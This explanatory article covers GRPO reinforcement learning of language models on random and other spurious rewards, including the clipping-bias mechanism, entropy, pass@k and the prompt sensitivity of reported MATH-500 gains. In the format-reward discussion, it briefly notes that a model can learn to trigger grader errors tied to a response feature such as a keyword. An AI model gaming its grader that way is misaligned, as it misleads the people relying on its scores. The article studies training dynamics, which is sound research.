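# Why language models improve when trained on random rewards: clipping bias, falling entropy and distribution sharpening

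## What is an uninformative reward, and how does GRPO use rewards?

When a language model is trained on random rewards, it writes answers to problems as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but a coin toss, instead of a check of the answer, decides which answers the training makes more likely. The rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet some models' test scores rise. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, on coin tosses raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The cause is still disputed, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of what happens when automatic graders make mistakes, lists it among the field's open disagreements.

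Several of the proposed explanations depend on how the training algorithm uses rewards to change the model, especially on a step called clipping.

### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws one at random according to these probabilities. In pretraining, an optimizer sets the probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters until the model predicts the next token well over a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned many ways of answering a mathematics question, some good and some bad, and which one appears in a given response depends partly on chance.

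In reinforcement learning, the language model is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A rollout is a response sampled during training.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each rollout. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs the response against tests. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, an open recipe for training models after pretraining, and credit the model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. Earlier methods relied on a second model trained to imitate human judgments. A programmatic check costs less and needs no human raters, but it checks only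 the final answer, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

### One step of GRPO

Most of the experiments on random rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network with the average reward of several responses sampled for the same problem.

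A step begins with sampling. The program takes a batch of problems and draws a group of $G$ rollouts for each from the current policy. The policy as it stands at this moment gets the name $\pi_{\text{old}}$, because the parameters are about to change and the program will need the old probabilities for comparison. It then scores the rollouts, which yields rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for each group, and converts the rewards into advantages:

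$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage means that the rollout scored above the group's average. If all the rewards in a group are equal, $s$ is zero and the program sets every advantage to zero, so the group has no effect on the model. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't distinguish the lines of reasoning that earned the reward from the rest. Some versions, including the one in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), don't divide by $s$, which changes the size of an advantage but not its sign.

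The program now moves the parameters in the direction that increases the following objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left\{ \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\Big( \rho_{i,t}\, A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \Big) \right\}$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}$$

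The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over problems $x$ and groups of rollouts from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Rollout $i$ is $y_i$, its length in tokens is $|y_i|$, its $t$-th token is $y_{i,t}$, and the tokens before that one are $y_{i,<t}$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, so a ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely since then. The function clip returns the ratio if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the nearer limit otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Shao and colleagues set that penalty to zero, partly so that it would not confuse their analysis.

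Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the value Shao and colleagues use, and a token had probability 0.50 when the program sampled it. If its rollout has a positive advantage, the updates push that probability up until it reaches 0.60, where the ratio is 1.2. Above that, the minimum of the two terms is a constant with zero gradient, so the token gives no further push. If the rollout has a negative advantage, the updates push the probability down until it reaches 0.40. The upper limit, clip-high, applies only to positive advantages, and the lower limit, clip-low, only to negative ones, so a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 0.35 still gets its full push upwards. Because all tokens share the same parameters, updates caused by other tokens can still carry a probability past the point where its own push ended.

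### When clipping can act

Sampling is the slow part of the procedure, so programs usually make several updates from one batch of rollouts. They can go over the same rollouts more than once, or split the batch into pieces and make one update per piece. Shao and colleagues split the batch. They drew 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, 1,024 in all, and made one update for every 128 rollouts, or eight per batch.

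At the first of these updates, the parameters are still the ones that produced the rollouts, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. That update changes the probabilities of all tokens, including those in rollouts that the program has not yet used, so from the second update on, some ratios can lie outside the range. In the setup of Shao and colleagues, clipping can therefore affect seven updates out of eight. In a run with one update per batch, it can never have an effect, even if the code contains it and $\varepsilon$ has its usual value. *DeepSeekMath* reports such a run. Its published algorithm allows repeated updates, but its own model received only one per batch. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, add that the program must compute the old and new probabilities in the same way, since otherwise the ratios can differ from 1 before any learning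 has taken place.

Experimenters can therefore switch clipping off without changing the objective, by making the piece as large as the batch.

### Four rollouts and a coin

Suppose the problem is 17 × 6 and the group has four rollouts. The first two give 102, which is right, and the last two give 92 and 112. A correct checker assigns the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The update makes the two right rollouts more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

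If a fair coin assigns the rewards instead, they might come out as 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are the same as before, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. One correct and one incorrect response become more likely, and one of each becomes less likely. These advantages depend only on the coin tosses, so they would be the same whatever the four responses said. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 would give an advantage of about +1.73 to the rewarded response and −0.58 to each of the others.

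When a coin flip decides each reward, four rollouts all get the same reward one time in eight, and 16 rollouts do so only one time in 32,768. Practically every group in the experiments of Shao and colleagues therefore had nonzero advantages. With correct rewards, many more groups have advantages of zero, because a model tends to solve an easy problem in every rollout and a hard one in none.

### Why the expected update is zero

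These pushes cancel on average. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define a random reward as one that takes the values 0 and 1 with equal probability, independently of the prompt and the response. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, because the formula subtracts the mean. The coin treats all $G$ rollouts alike, so all of them have the same expected advantage, and $G$ equal numbers that sum to zero must each be zero. Since the coin takes no account of what the responses say, this is true given any set of responses:

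$$\mathbb{E}(A_i \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_G) = 0$$

When a fair coin decides the reward, Chen and colleagues prove that the advantage is distributed symmetrically around zero, which is a stronger result than a zero mean. With a biased coin, the distribution is no longer symmetric but its mean is still zero, so the argument also applies to the runs in which Shao and colleagues gave rewards with a probability other than one half.

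Without clipping, a token contributes $A_i \nabla_\theta \rho_{i,t}$ to the gradient, the direction in which the parameters move. The advantage depends on the coin alone and the gradient of the ratio on the text alone, so the expectation of the product splits into a product of expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}(A_i\, \nabla_\theta \rho_{i,t}) = \mathbb{E}(A_i)\; \mathbb{E}(\nabla_\theta \rho_{i,t}) = 0$$

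Shao and colleagues give this derivation, and Park and colleagues give the same one for a simpler algorithm without ratios.

If a model answers a problem correctly 70% of the time, about 70% of its randomly rewarded rollouts are correct, but so are about 70% of its penalized ones. The two effects cancel, so the model's improvement can't be explained by random rewards falling mostly on right answers.

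The derivation assumes that the parameters are independent of the coin tosses used in the update. This is true for the first update on a batch, and it stays true throughout a single pass if each group is kept within one minibatch. On a second pass over the same rollouts, the tosses have already changed the parameters, so the expectation no longer factors exactly.

Mao and colleagues express the lack of information differently. Two training runs could have identical random draws throughout but different answer checkers, one correct and one that accepts 92 as the answer to 17 × 6. Under random rewards, the two runs would be the same at every step because neither uses its checker. Any improvement in the model would therefore happen without the reward providing information about which answers are correct. The theorem does not rule out improvement, since the model still receives the problems,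 usually with an instruction to reason step by step, and the updates still change it.

### Graders no better than chance

Separate theoretical work on graders that make mistakes leads to the same prediction. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader by how often it rewards correct responses (the true positive rate) and how often it rewards wrong ones (the false positive rate). Youden's index, $J$, is the first rate minus the second. A perfect grader has $J = 1$. One that misses 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has $J = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. A coin, even a biased one, rewards correct and wrong responses equally often, so its $J$ is 0.

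Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. For the simplest case, in which a response is either good or bad, Rad and colleagues derive the average course of training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Wrong answers die out when $J$ is positive, though more slowly with a noisier grader, and displace the correct ones when $J$ is negative. When $J = 0$, the right-hand side is zero, so $p$ doesn't change. In their experiments, a three-billion-parameter model trained to write Python programs improved when $J$ was positive and got worse when it was negative.

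The equation describes an average over infinitely many rollouts. Real groups are small, so the sampled responses differ from that average, which adds random motion that Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift in a small population. The size of this motion grows with the learning rate and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{G}$. A model trained on coin-toss rewards can therefore end a single run better or worse than it began. But a gain that recurs across runs needs a cause that the equation leaves out. Clipping is a candidate, since Rad and colleagues work in the limit of small update steps, where its contribution drops out of the leading term.

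### Random, format and wrong-answer rewards

The literature often speaks of spurious rewards, a wider class than random ones. Shao and colleagues compared five kinds of reward on the same models and problems:

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | The rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer matches the reference answer | the response and the right answer |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training | the response and the model's earlier answers |
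| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | the response |
| Wrong answer | its answer matches a majority answer that is known to be wrong | the response and a wrong label |
| Random | a coin toss comes up 1 | nothing |

Only the reward in the last row is unrelated to the response, and the zero-gradient argument applies only to that reward. With the format reward, if two rollouts in a group of four put their answer in a box, those two get +1 and the others get −1. Later groups with both kinds of rollout push the model in the same direction, so it learns to use the box. This can explain some improvement in the score, whether or not the model also learns mathematics. The system prompt of Qwen2.5-Math includes an instruction to box the answer, and a model that follows its instructions and finishes with a readable answer will lose fewer points in grading. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction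 in their survey of grading errors. A model can learn to trigger an error that depends on some feature of the response, such as a keyword, but not one that occurs at random.

Shao and colleagues also tested rewards for wrong answers. They kept only the training problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, and rewarded agreement with that answer. Such a grader never rewards a correct response, so its $J$ is negative and the equation above predicts decline, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved. Shao and colleagues conjecture that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward still favors largely sound reasoning. They also conjecture that the reward works partly like a format reward, because a rollout must end in an extractable answer to receive it. They did not test either idea separately. Both are plausible, but both depend on a link between reward and response that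 random rewards lack. Gains from format or wrong-answer rewards are therefore weak evidence about random rewards, which are the pure case of an uninformative reward and harder to explain.

### Entropy and pass@k

Two measurements recur in the experiments. Entropy describes how widely a policy spreads its probability. At a single position, with $h$ for the text so far and $a$ for a possible next token, it is

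$$H(h) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

With natural logarithms, a model that gives two tokens a probability of 50% each has an entropy of 0.69 at that position. If it gives one token 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06, and if it gives one token 100%, the entropy is 0. Chen and colleagues define entropy over whole responses, while Park and colleagues report an average over token positions, so their figures are not on the same scale. When entropy is low, repeated samples are nearly alike but not necessarily right, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer has an entropy of zero.

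The other measurement, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses to a problem is correct. If the model solves problem $x$ with probability $q(x)$ on a single attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-q(x))^k$, and so

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left\{ 1 - (1-q(x))^k \right\}$$

where the expectation is an average over the test problems. For $k = 1$ this is ordinary accuracy on sampled responses, the kind of score that Shao and colleagues report for MATH-500. Larger values of $k$ bring out differences that accuracy hides. Consider a test with two problems. One model solves each of them half the time; another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts per problem the first model reaches 99.6%, and the second is still at 50%. If training turned the first model into the second, its accuracy would not change,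 its entropy would very probably fall, and it would have lost the ability to solve one of the two problems.

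## How much did models gain from random rewards?

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with answers, and changed only the reward between runs. Each run took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs. They tested the model with the system prompt that Alibaba supplies with it and scored one response to each problem in MATH-500. Because scores vary from step to step, they averaged each one over ten training steps, except the score before training.

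The model started at 49.4% on a test of 500 problems. After 300 steps, it scored 70.8% with random rewards and 78.5% with correct ones. The gain from random rewards was 21.4 points, or 107 more correct answers. A single score on this test has a standard error of about two points, so the choice of problems can't account for a gain this large.

The first published gains were smaller than those in the June 2025 paper. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, listed them in May 2025 in his newsletter, Interconnects, in the article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. The table compares the two sets of gains, in percentage points on MATH-500.

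| Reward | First release, May 2025 | June paper, step 150 | June paper, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.6 | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 23.2 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | 21.2 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | 15.8 | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | 19.8 | 22.0 | 13.8 |

Random rewards worked more slowly than the others, which produced large gains within the first 50 steps. An earlier caption to Shao and colleagues' main figure was for accuracy after 150 steps instead of 300, so longer training probably explains why the random-reward gain rose from 15.8 to 21.4 points. It doesn't explain the change for correct rewards, because the correct-reward run in the June paper had already gained 28.8 points by step 150, about four more than in May. The gains from majority-vote and wrong-answer rewards were also three to four points higher, which suggests that something else in the training or grading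 had changed.

The format reward lost more than eight points between steps 150 and 300, which moved random rewards from last place to second to last. The ranking of the weaker rewards therefore depends on when training stops. Shao and colleagues also used a method from earlier work to train the model on a single problem with its correct answer, which raised its score by 26.0 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B evidently needs very little correct feedback to improve on this test.

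The researchers report similar trends on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), but the size of those gains is uncertain. Their text lists AMC gains of 13.8 points from format rewards, 24.1 from wrong-answer rewards and 21.4 from random rewards. These figures are identical to those for MATH-500, which looks like a copying error. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller version of the model, took more than 100 steps to benefit from random rewards and gained only 4.9 points on AMC.

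### Coins with other odds

In the main experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded each response with a probability of 0.5. They also tried 0.7, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. At 0, the model doesn't change. At the other values, accuracy fluctuated for a while, then rose by 15 to 20 points and stayed up. The probability affected how soon accuracy rose but had little effect on the level it reached.

The run with a reward probability of 0.001 is the most surprising. A batch has 1,024 rollouts, so on average about one of them gets a reward. More than a third of batches contain no rewarded rollout and so provide no gradient. A rewarded rollout is almost always the only one in its group of 16, in which case it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the other fifteen gets −0.26. About 98% of groups have no effect on the model, whereas with a fair coin nearly every group affects it. The score still rose by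 a similar amount, which suggests that the gain doesn't require many rewards.

Studies disagree on how reliably the gain appears. Shao and colleagues repeated the standard run with several random seeds and found consistent gains, which disappeared on average when they removed clipping. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, however, saw GRPO improve a model with one seed and make it worse with another.

### Llama 3 and OLMo 2

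Shao and colleagues used the same training procedure and rewards on eight more models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models from Meta, and two versions of OLMo 2, an Allen Institute for AI model with public training data.

Both OLMo 2 models stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with correct and majority-vote rewards, which carry information about the answer. Random, format and wrong-answer rewards generally left the Llama and OLMo models' scores about the same or lowered them. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models fell in between, with clear gains at both sizes (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) from every reward except the random one. Shao and colleagues observed that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards, and they conjecture that larger models retain more knowledge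 from pretraining that this training can bring out.

These results make it unlikely that random rewards improve language models in general, though the division between model families is not absolute. Mao and colleagues have since found that some OLMo 2 checkpoints gain from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic, but only in some runs.

Models that had already been through reinforcement learning hardly improved. Shao and colleagues tested three, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the version that Alibaba had finished training for users. It improved very little with any reward, even when it was rewarded for correct answers. The researchers conjecture that the earlier training had already produced the available gains.

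### Two years of the AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder than MATH-500 and has new questions every year. Shao and colleagues tested their models on the 2024 and 2025 exams, averaging over eight attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct rewards, 10.3 with format rewards and 10.2 with either wrong-answer or random rewards. On AIME 2025, correct rewards clearly helped more than the other rewards, which changed the score by between -0.4 and +4.5 points.

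Each exam has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. A gain of 10.2 points means about three more questions solved, and a gain of 4.5 points means between one and two more. Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may mean nothing.

The 2025 questions did not exist when Alibaba released the model, so it can't have seen them in pretraining. Shao and colleagues suggest that these questions are less like what the model learned in pretraining, so spurious rewards have little to bring out. The model could also have memorized answers to older tests, but that would need separate evidence. The 2025 exam may also be harder, since the eight other models all scored lower and gained less on it. The AIME results are therefore a reason for caution about the MATH-500 gain, but they are too coarse to show how much of it would carry over to new problems.

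### The same model with other prompts

A gain also depends on the starting score, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends heavily on the prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, two months before the random-reward results appeared. They tested the untrained model with several templates, the fixed text that a program wraps around each question. Shao and colleagues later tested the same untrained model with five prompts. The table combines both sets of results. Its last column gives the share of responses that followed the format well enough for the grader to read an answer.

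| Text around the problem | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Readable answers (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 template, a dialogue with tags for reasoning and answer | 0.0 | not reported | Liu and colleagues |
| Alibaba's default prompt | 49.4 | 78.9 | Shao and colleagues |
| Alibaba's default prompt | 50.6 | not reported | Liu and colleagues |
| The label "Math Problem" | 55.8 | 72.1 | Shao and colleagues |
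| Prompt from a standardized evaluation | 61.6 | 93.1 | Shao and colleagues |
| Four solved examples | 61.6 | not reported | Liu and colleagues |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, a training project | 63.2 | 85.4 | Shao and colleagues |
| "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 | Shao and colleagues |
| Nothing | 69.0 | not reported | Liu and colleagues |

The placeholder text is lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that typesetters use to fill a page. It has nothing to do with mathematics and contains no instructions, yet using it as the prompt raised accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards. Shao and colleagues announced the result in a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. They had picked the text at random, making it about as long as the prompt from the standardized evaluation, and the high score surprised them. They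 note in their paper that other randomly picked prompts do not always improve the score.

Alibaba included question-and-answer pairs in the model's pretraining data, and Liu and colleagues suspect that each answer directly followed its question. This would explain why the model does best with no template, since a bare question would look more like the training text than a question in a template. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Liu and colleagues found that an unsuitable template can destroy the model's ability to reason, which training then rebuilds. Part of a measured gain can therefore come from repairing damage that the prompt caused.

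Unreadable answers explain only part of the differences between prompts. With the default prompt, the grader could read an answer in 78.9% of responses, and about 63% of those answers were right. If the remaining responses had also been readable and equally accurate, the score would have risen by about 13 points. But the placeholder text raised the share of readable responses by only 5.2 points, so at least 14 of its 19.4-point gain must have come from better answers. The "Math Problem" label raised accuracy by 6.4 points even though fewer answers were readable. So the prompt also changes how the model works through a problem. Shao and colleagues also had the model begin each response with a statement that it would use Python, which encourages it to reason in code, and its score rose to 64.4%.

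### How much remains with a higher starting score?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They found that most of the papers reported a score for the untrained model well below the figure in Alibaba's own releases or in standardized evaluations. In several papers, even the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when properly tested. They attribute the low starting scores to avoidable choices, such as an unsuitable prompt or sampling temperature, a short limit on response length, or a poor method of extracting answers. The extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points, according to the survey by Gupta and Joshi.

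Chandak and colleagues put Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH-500 at 64.3% instead of 49.4%, using the standardized evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. After 150 steps of training on random rewards, the model scored 65.0%, which is 0.7 points higher. The following table shows how much of the gains after 300 steps remains with different starting scores.

| Starting score (%) | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards |
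|---|---|---|
| 49.4 (default prompt) | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| 63.2 (SimpleRL-Zoo prompt) | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| 64.3 (standardized evaluation) | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| 68.8 (placeholder text) | 2.0 | 9.7 |

Measured from the default prompt's starting score, random rewards produce almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The share falls to half with the SimpleRL-Zoo starting score and to a fifth with the placeholder-text score, where the gain from random rewards is two points, no larger than the sampling error. Shao and colleagues write in their abstract that the gain from random rewards nearly matches the gain from correct ones, but this is true only for the default prompt, which has the lowest starting score. Correct rewards lead by 7.7 points whichever starting score is used.

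The table compares an untrained model that has a good prompt with trained models that still have the default one, and a better prompt might raise the trained models' scores too. Liu and colleagues independently got 50.6% with the same template, so the low starting score is not a measurement error. Shao and colleagues ran a fairer test, training the model with each prompt for about 140 steps and evaluating it with the same prompt. The model ended at similar scores with the default prompt, the "Math Problem" label and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt. Since the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt started 13.8 points above the default, the model gained about 13.8 points less with it. Random rewards had added only 15.6 points after 150 steps with the default prompt, so there was probably little left to gain with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt in a run of that length.

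A user could therefore have gotten most of the improvement on MATH-500 from the untrained model by changing the prompt. Shao and colleagues similarly write in the abstract of the February 2026 revision of their paper that large gains from random rewards can arise without reflecting "genuine capability improvements".

However, a low starting score is not enough to produce a gain. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0%, far below Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and random rewards did not help it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had room to improve because it could already solve many more problems than it did with its default prompt. But its low score does not explain why training closed part of that gap. Researchers can try several prompts and keep the one with the best score. Random rewards can't select better responses in this way, so something else must have moved the model towards them.

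## How can clipping move a model when the rewards average out to nothing?

Shao and colleagues mainly attribute the gains from random rewards to a bias in GRPO's clipping step. They argue that with clipping, the updates from random rewards no longer cancel exactly, and that the remainder makes the model's likely tokens even more likely. Their June 2025 abstract left the exact mechanism to future work. Their revised abstract of February 2026 presents the clipping bias as the explanation, but Mao and colleagues still called it a conjecture in October 2026. It is easy to prove that the bias exists, but harder to work out which way it moves a model.

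### Why common responses don't gain from being common

In a talk about their paper, Shao and colleagues call it intuitive but inaccurate to think that random rewards make a model write code more often because most of the rewarded responses already contain code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, so a fair coin would reward almost twice as many responses with code as without. Under this hypothesis, code would become more frequent because rewarding a behavior makes it more frequent.

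It leaves out the responses that get no reward, which therefore have a negative advantage. Code makes up the same share of these penalized responses as of the rewarded ones, as is also true of right and wrong answers, so the pushes toward and away from code cancel on average.

The updates would cancel on average even if the program used the raw rewards of 0 and 1, which never penalize a response. The probabilities of all options must add up to one, so rewarding one option lowers the probabilities of the others. A model computes a score for each option, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model chooses code with probability 0.65 and plain language with probability 0.35. One unit of reward for code raises the score of code by 0.35 times the learning rate, and one unit for plain language lowers it by 0.65 times the learning rate. Because the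 rewards are random, on average 65% of them go to code and 35% to plain language, so the average change in the score is zero.

### The expected push on one token

Shao and colleagues define the clipping bias as the expected gradient with clipping minus the expected gradient without it. Under random rewards, the expected gradient without clipping is zero, so the bias equals the expected gradient with clipping.

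Consider one token with ratio $\rho$, and suppose that its advantage $A$ has a mean of zero and is independent of $\rho$. The positive and negative advantages then have equal weight on average:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}(\max(A, 0)) = \mathbb{E}(\max(-A, 0))$$

In the GRPO objective, the token contributes $A \min(\rho, 1+\varepsilon)$ if its advantage is positive and $A \max(\rho, 1-\varepsilon)$ if it is negative. The average over coin tosses is

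$$J(\rho) = \mu \left( \min(\rho,\, 1+\varepsilon) - \max(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon) \right)$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \begin{cases} +\mu\, \nabla_\theta \rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon < \rho < 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\, \nabla_\theta \rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

Inside the clipping range, the upward and downward pushes cancel as before. If the ratio is 1.3 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a positive advantage has no effect because the ratio is already above the upper limit of 1.2, but a negative advantage still pushes the token down at full strength, so the average push is downward. If the ratio is 0.7, only positive advantages have an effect, so the average push is upward.

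Shao and colleagues derive the same formula case by case. One line of their June 2025 derivation misprints the condition for an unclipped push with a negative advantage as a ratio below $1-\varepsilon$, when it should be above that limit, but the final formula is correct. Qiang Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, proves the equivalent result for any zero-mean advantage that takes both signs. The expected objective is then flat for ratios from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ and falls on either side of that range. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives the same shape for a grader with 50% noise, and warns that putting the average advantage into the clipped objective is generally invalid. Here that would give zero everywhere and hide the bias.

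The strength of the bias depends on the probability of a reward. With a fair coin and 16 rollouts, Chen and colleagues calculate an average absolute advantage of about 0.967, so $\mu$ is about 0.48. If the reward probability is 0.001, nearly all groups have advantages of zero and $\mu$ is only about 0.004, roughly 125 times smaller. Yet Shao and colleagues' model improved by a similar amount at both probabilities. AdamW, the usual optimizer for this kind of training, rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, so a weak gradient doesn't necessarily mean slow learning. Still, nothing in the formula predicts such similar gains.

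### A likely token and a rare one

The formula sets the same limits on the ratio for every token, but their effect depends on the token's probability. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token that had a probability of 0.85 when the program sampled it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. The token can never reach this limit because no probability can exceed 1, so the downward push never occurs. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024.

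The following table shows what happens if earlier updates on the same batch have changed the probabilities of these tokens. For simplicity, the advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The last three columns give the factor that multiplies the gradient of the ratio.

| Probability when sampled | Limits | Probability now | Ratio | Push if advantage is +1 | Push if advantage is −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
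| 0.85 | 0.68 and 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.12 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 and 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.76 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 and 0.024 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 and 0.024 | 0.01 | 0.50 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

In general, the upper limit is out of reach for any token whose probability was above $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.83 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Such tokens are common. Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on school mathematics problems. Before training, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9, which is above this threshold, at 78% of positions. But at 63% of positions its probability was already at least 0.99 and could hardly rise further, so a bias towards likely tokens can matter only at the other 37%.

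A habit can be common and still be below the threshold. If a single token decided whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code, and that token had a probability of 0.65, the upper limit would be 0.78, which its probability could reach.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the bias on a very likely token is never negative and so raises its probability, while rare tokens soon reach their upper limit. Over many batches, the model would concentrate probability on tokens that were already likely. They build on Yu and colleagues' finding that clipping makes a model explore less when the rewards are correct. Chen and colleagues restate the argument in terms of how far a token's probability can rise before clip-high acts, which is at most $\varepsilon$ times its old value. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that is 0.004 for a token at 0.02 and 0.16 for one at 0.80. Consistent with this argument, the average probability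 of the tokens that Qwen2.5-Math-7B sampled rose when Shao and colleagues trained it on random rewards with clipping.

### What the lower limit changes

The upper limit alone does not establish this conclusion. In the table, the token that started at a probability of 0.85 gets an upward push only while its probability is below 0.68. The bias can therefore undo part of a fall, but it does not directly push the token above 0.85. Shao and colleagues describe the bias as discouraging the model from leaving the clipping range, and Liu's result shows that it does not push the ratio toward any particular value within that range.

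The room-to-grow argument has the same gap, because the room to fall also grows with a token's probability. A token at 0.85 can fall by 0.17 before clip-low stops further pushes down, but it can rise by only 0.15 before it reaches 1. A token at 0.02 can move by only 0.004 in either direction within a batch before clip-high or clip-low takes effect. Neither limit is a hard barrier, as Liu also points out, because clipping only removes the incentive to go further.

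The advantage of likely tokens appears only when all the tokens at a position are considered together. The program samples each token $a$ with its old probability $\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$, and the same quantity is in the denominator of the ratio, so the two cancel. Apart from the weighting by response length, the bias at one position becomes

$$\text{bias} = \mu\, \nabla_\theta \left( P_{\text{low}} - P_{\text{high}} \right)$$

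Here $P_{\text{high}}$ is the total current probability of all tokens above their upper limits, and $P_{\text{low}}$ is the total for all tokens below their lower limits. On average, an update lowers the first total and raises the second. For a token inside its range with current probability $\pi$, softmax gives a change in score proportional to

$$\mu\, \pi \left( P_{\text{high}} - P_{\text{low}} \right)$$

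So if $P_{\text{high}}$ is larger than $P_{\text{low}}$, every token inside its range gains, and the most likely one gains most.

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.85 and fifteen others have 0.01 each. By chance, the first updates raise five of the rare tokens to 0.015, lower five to 0.005, and leave the rest unchanged. Then $P_{\text{high}}$ is 0.075 and $P_{\text{low}}$ is 0.025. Leaving out $\mu$ and the learning rate, the bias raises the score of the likely token by 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425 and the score of each unchanged rare token by 0.0005. Each of the five raised tokens loses 0.014, and each of the five lowered tokens gains 0.005. The likely token gains far more than any other, although its ratio is still 1. It gains because clipping limits the rare tokens that rose, and its own upper limit, which it cannot reach, has no effect.

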